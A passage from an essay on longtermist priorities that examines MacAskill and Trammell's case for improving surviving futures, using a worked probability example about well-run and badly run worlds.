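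MacAskill cautiously concludes that improving surviving futures is roughly comparable in priority to increasing the chance of survival, and says that doubts about tractability are the strongest argument against it. The dependence on the top point doesn't refute this conclusion, but it means that ratios like 36 and 9,801 support it less than they seem to.

He and Trammell also have an argument that doesn't depend on the top point. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and surviving futures score 19% on average. If it is badly run, the risk is 38% and they score 1% on average. Now suppose we learn that a catastrophe would have happened if we hadn't prevented it. The world is then 95% likely to be badly run, so we should expect a score of 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%, compared with 10% before we learned this. The future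 we saved is about a fifth as good as we would have expected, and that ratio would be the same with a different top point.
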